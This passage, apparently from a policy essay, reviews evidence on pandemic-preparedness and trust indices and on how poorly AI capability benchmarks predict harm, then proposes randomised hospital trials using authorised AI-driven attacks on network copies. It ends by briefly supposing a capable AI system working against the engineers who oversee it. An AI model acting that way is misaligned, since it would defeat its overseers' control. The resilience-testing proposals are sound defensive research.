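The result also depends on who estimated the deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the link between the overall index and mortality disappeared. Only the risk environment still predicted lower mortality. Two of the researchers, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had written the 2021 edition of the index, so they had some stake in the outcome, although they also reported the unfavourable results.

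Other studies confirm how much the answer depends on the adjustments. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a higher score went with about 3 per cent more reported deaths 300 days into a country's outbreak. The same difference in score went with 7 per cent fewer deaths after correcting for missing data, and 10 per cent fewer after also correcting for age. Only the last figure was close to statistically significant. Timing mattered too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

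*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME's estimates, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. It separated the infection rate from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for more factors, including altitude, smoking and body weight. None of the 12 preparedness measures it tested had a meaningful link with either outcome.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, suggests that the index may mostly reflect a country's general level of development. It covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all of them, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within the richer and poorer groups separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Splitting the countries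 into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, but the result is a reason for caution about any index on which rich countries score highest.

This matters for the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework because it took much of its biological data for Australia from the same index. Australia had one of the lowest mortality ratios in Ledesma and colleagues' study, but it is an island that closed its borders, and the index was not designed to measure how well a country could keep a virus out.

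### Trust

Bollyky and colleagues found that infection rates were more strongly linked to trust than to preparedness. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If the links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government might have prevented about 13 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people might have prevented about 40 per cent. High-trust societies also tend to have less corruption, which was linked to fewer infections too, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from trust.

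Studies within countries give some support. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower mortality where social trust was higher. But *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?* describes research in which infections peaked early where trust was very low or very high, perhaps because people who trust one another mix more freely.

With AI, too, trust could either reduce or increase vulnerability. People who trust officials may obey an instruction to disconnect a dangerous system, but people who trust strangers may be easier for an AI-assisted fraudster to deceive. An index that counted trust only as a strength would miss the second effect. Leaving trust out because it is hard to measure could be a worse mistake, since the capacities that are easy to measure predicted little in the pandemic.

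### What capability scores predict

Vulnerability scores look weak partly because researchers could check one of them against millions of COVID-19 deaths. Capability scores have not had a comparable test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It also reports that systematic data on harm from AI are limited for most risks. Without such data, nobody can calculate how well capability scores predicted later harm.

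A model's test score is probably only loosely connected to the harm it causes. The model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score. A test also leaves out much of what determines the harm, such as how many criminals use the model and how quickly victims recover. A model could double its score on a hacking benchmark without causing more damage if the attacks it has learned no longer work on most networks. It could also cause far more damage with a slightly higher score if the improvement let it complete the one step that had stopped attackers before.

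A developer can repeat capability tests under the same conditions and use them to compare a model with and without its safeguards. The tests can also give early warning, since a model has to be able to do something before anyone can misuse that ability. These advantages justify continuing the tests, but a capability score doesn't measure expected harm, just as an earthquake's magnitude doesn't measure how many people it will kill.

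Capabilities are much easier to score than vulnerability, but researchers lack good evidence that either kind of score predicts catastrophic harm. The difference in measurability is therefore smaller than it first appears. Ease of scoring may explain why researchers run so many capability tests, but it does not justify giving the results more weight.

### Testing whether resilience measures work

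Bengio and colleagues note that many resilience measures for AI are at an early stage and that others have not been systematically evaluated. There is especially little evidence on how AI interacts with larger systems such as health care and finance, where failures may be unexpected. Casper and Mindermann list resilience among their research priorities but note that it is difficult to prepare for unknown incidents. They see the cyberthreats that have followed Anthropic's Mythos model as practice for those that later models will bring.

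Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that score well on their indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. That would be a useful start, but it could repeat the early mistake with COVID-19. Public incident reporting is one of the 16 indicators, so a company that scores well on it will tend to have more incidents on record. A secretive company could look safer only because its failures aren't made public.

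An experiment could avoid much of this problem. Suppose a health service with 200 hospitals can fund offline backups and paper drills for only 100 of them this year. It chooses the 100 at random and equips the rest next year. Before the work begins, researchers score every hospital on indicators like those in the framework and publish their predictions. Six months later, authorised testers use an AI model to attack a copy of each hospital's network, so that no patient is at risk, while the staff try to keep essential services running. The testers use an older model for half the hospitals in each group and a newer one for the rest.

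The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of hospitals that fail to restore essential services within a day:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| **No backups or drills** | 40% | 80% |
| **Backups and drills** | 10% | 60% |

In this example, preparation prevents three-quarters of the failures against the older model but only a quarter against the newer one. Each row also gives two points on a fragility curve, where the intensity is the model's capability. If the researchers knew both models' benchmark scores, they could see how much a higher score adds to the damage. They could also check which indicators had predicted the failures and drop those that had not.

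If each figure came from 50 hospitals, the gap between 40 and 10 per cent would be clear, but the gap between 80 and 60 per cent could plausibly be due to chance. Studying real attacks would take much longer. If preparation cut the chance of a long closure from 50 to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 55 attacks on prepared hospitals and 55 on unprepared ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 100 hospitals in each group, and criminals seriously attacking 5 per cent of them each year, that would take about 11 years.

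Real attacks would still be worth recording, because testers may not behave like criminals. Researchers should count cancelled operations and diverted ambulances rather than reported attacks, since a hospital with better monitoring will report more attacks. Where possible, they should also randomise whole regions rather than individual hospitals, because if attackers moved from prepared hospitals to unprepared ones nearby, the difference between the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of preparation.

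The same approach could test some defences against rarer dangers. A health agency could add harmless genetic material to sewage and measure how long its laboratories take to detect it. A power company could switch off its AI model on a quiet night and see whether its engineers can run the grid by hand. These exercises could reveal that a defence fails even under easy conditions. Passing them would be much weaker evidence that the defence would hold in a catastrophe, because neither exercise would reproduce an engineered pandemic or a capable AI system working against the engineers.
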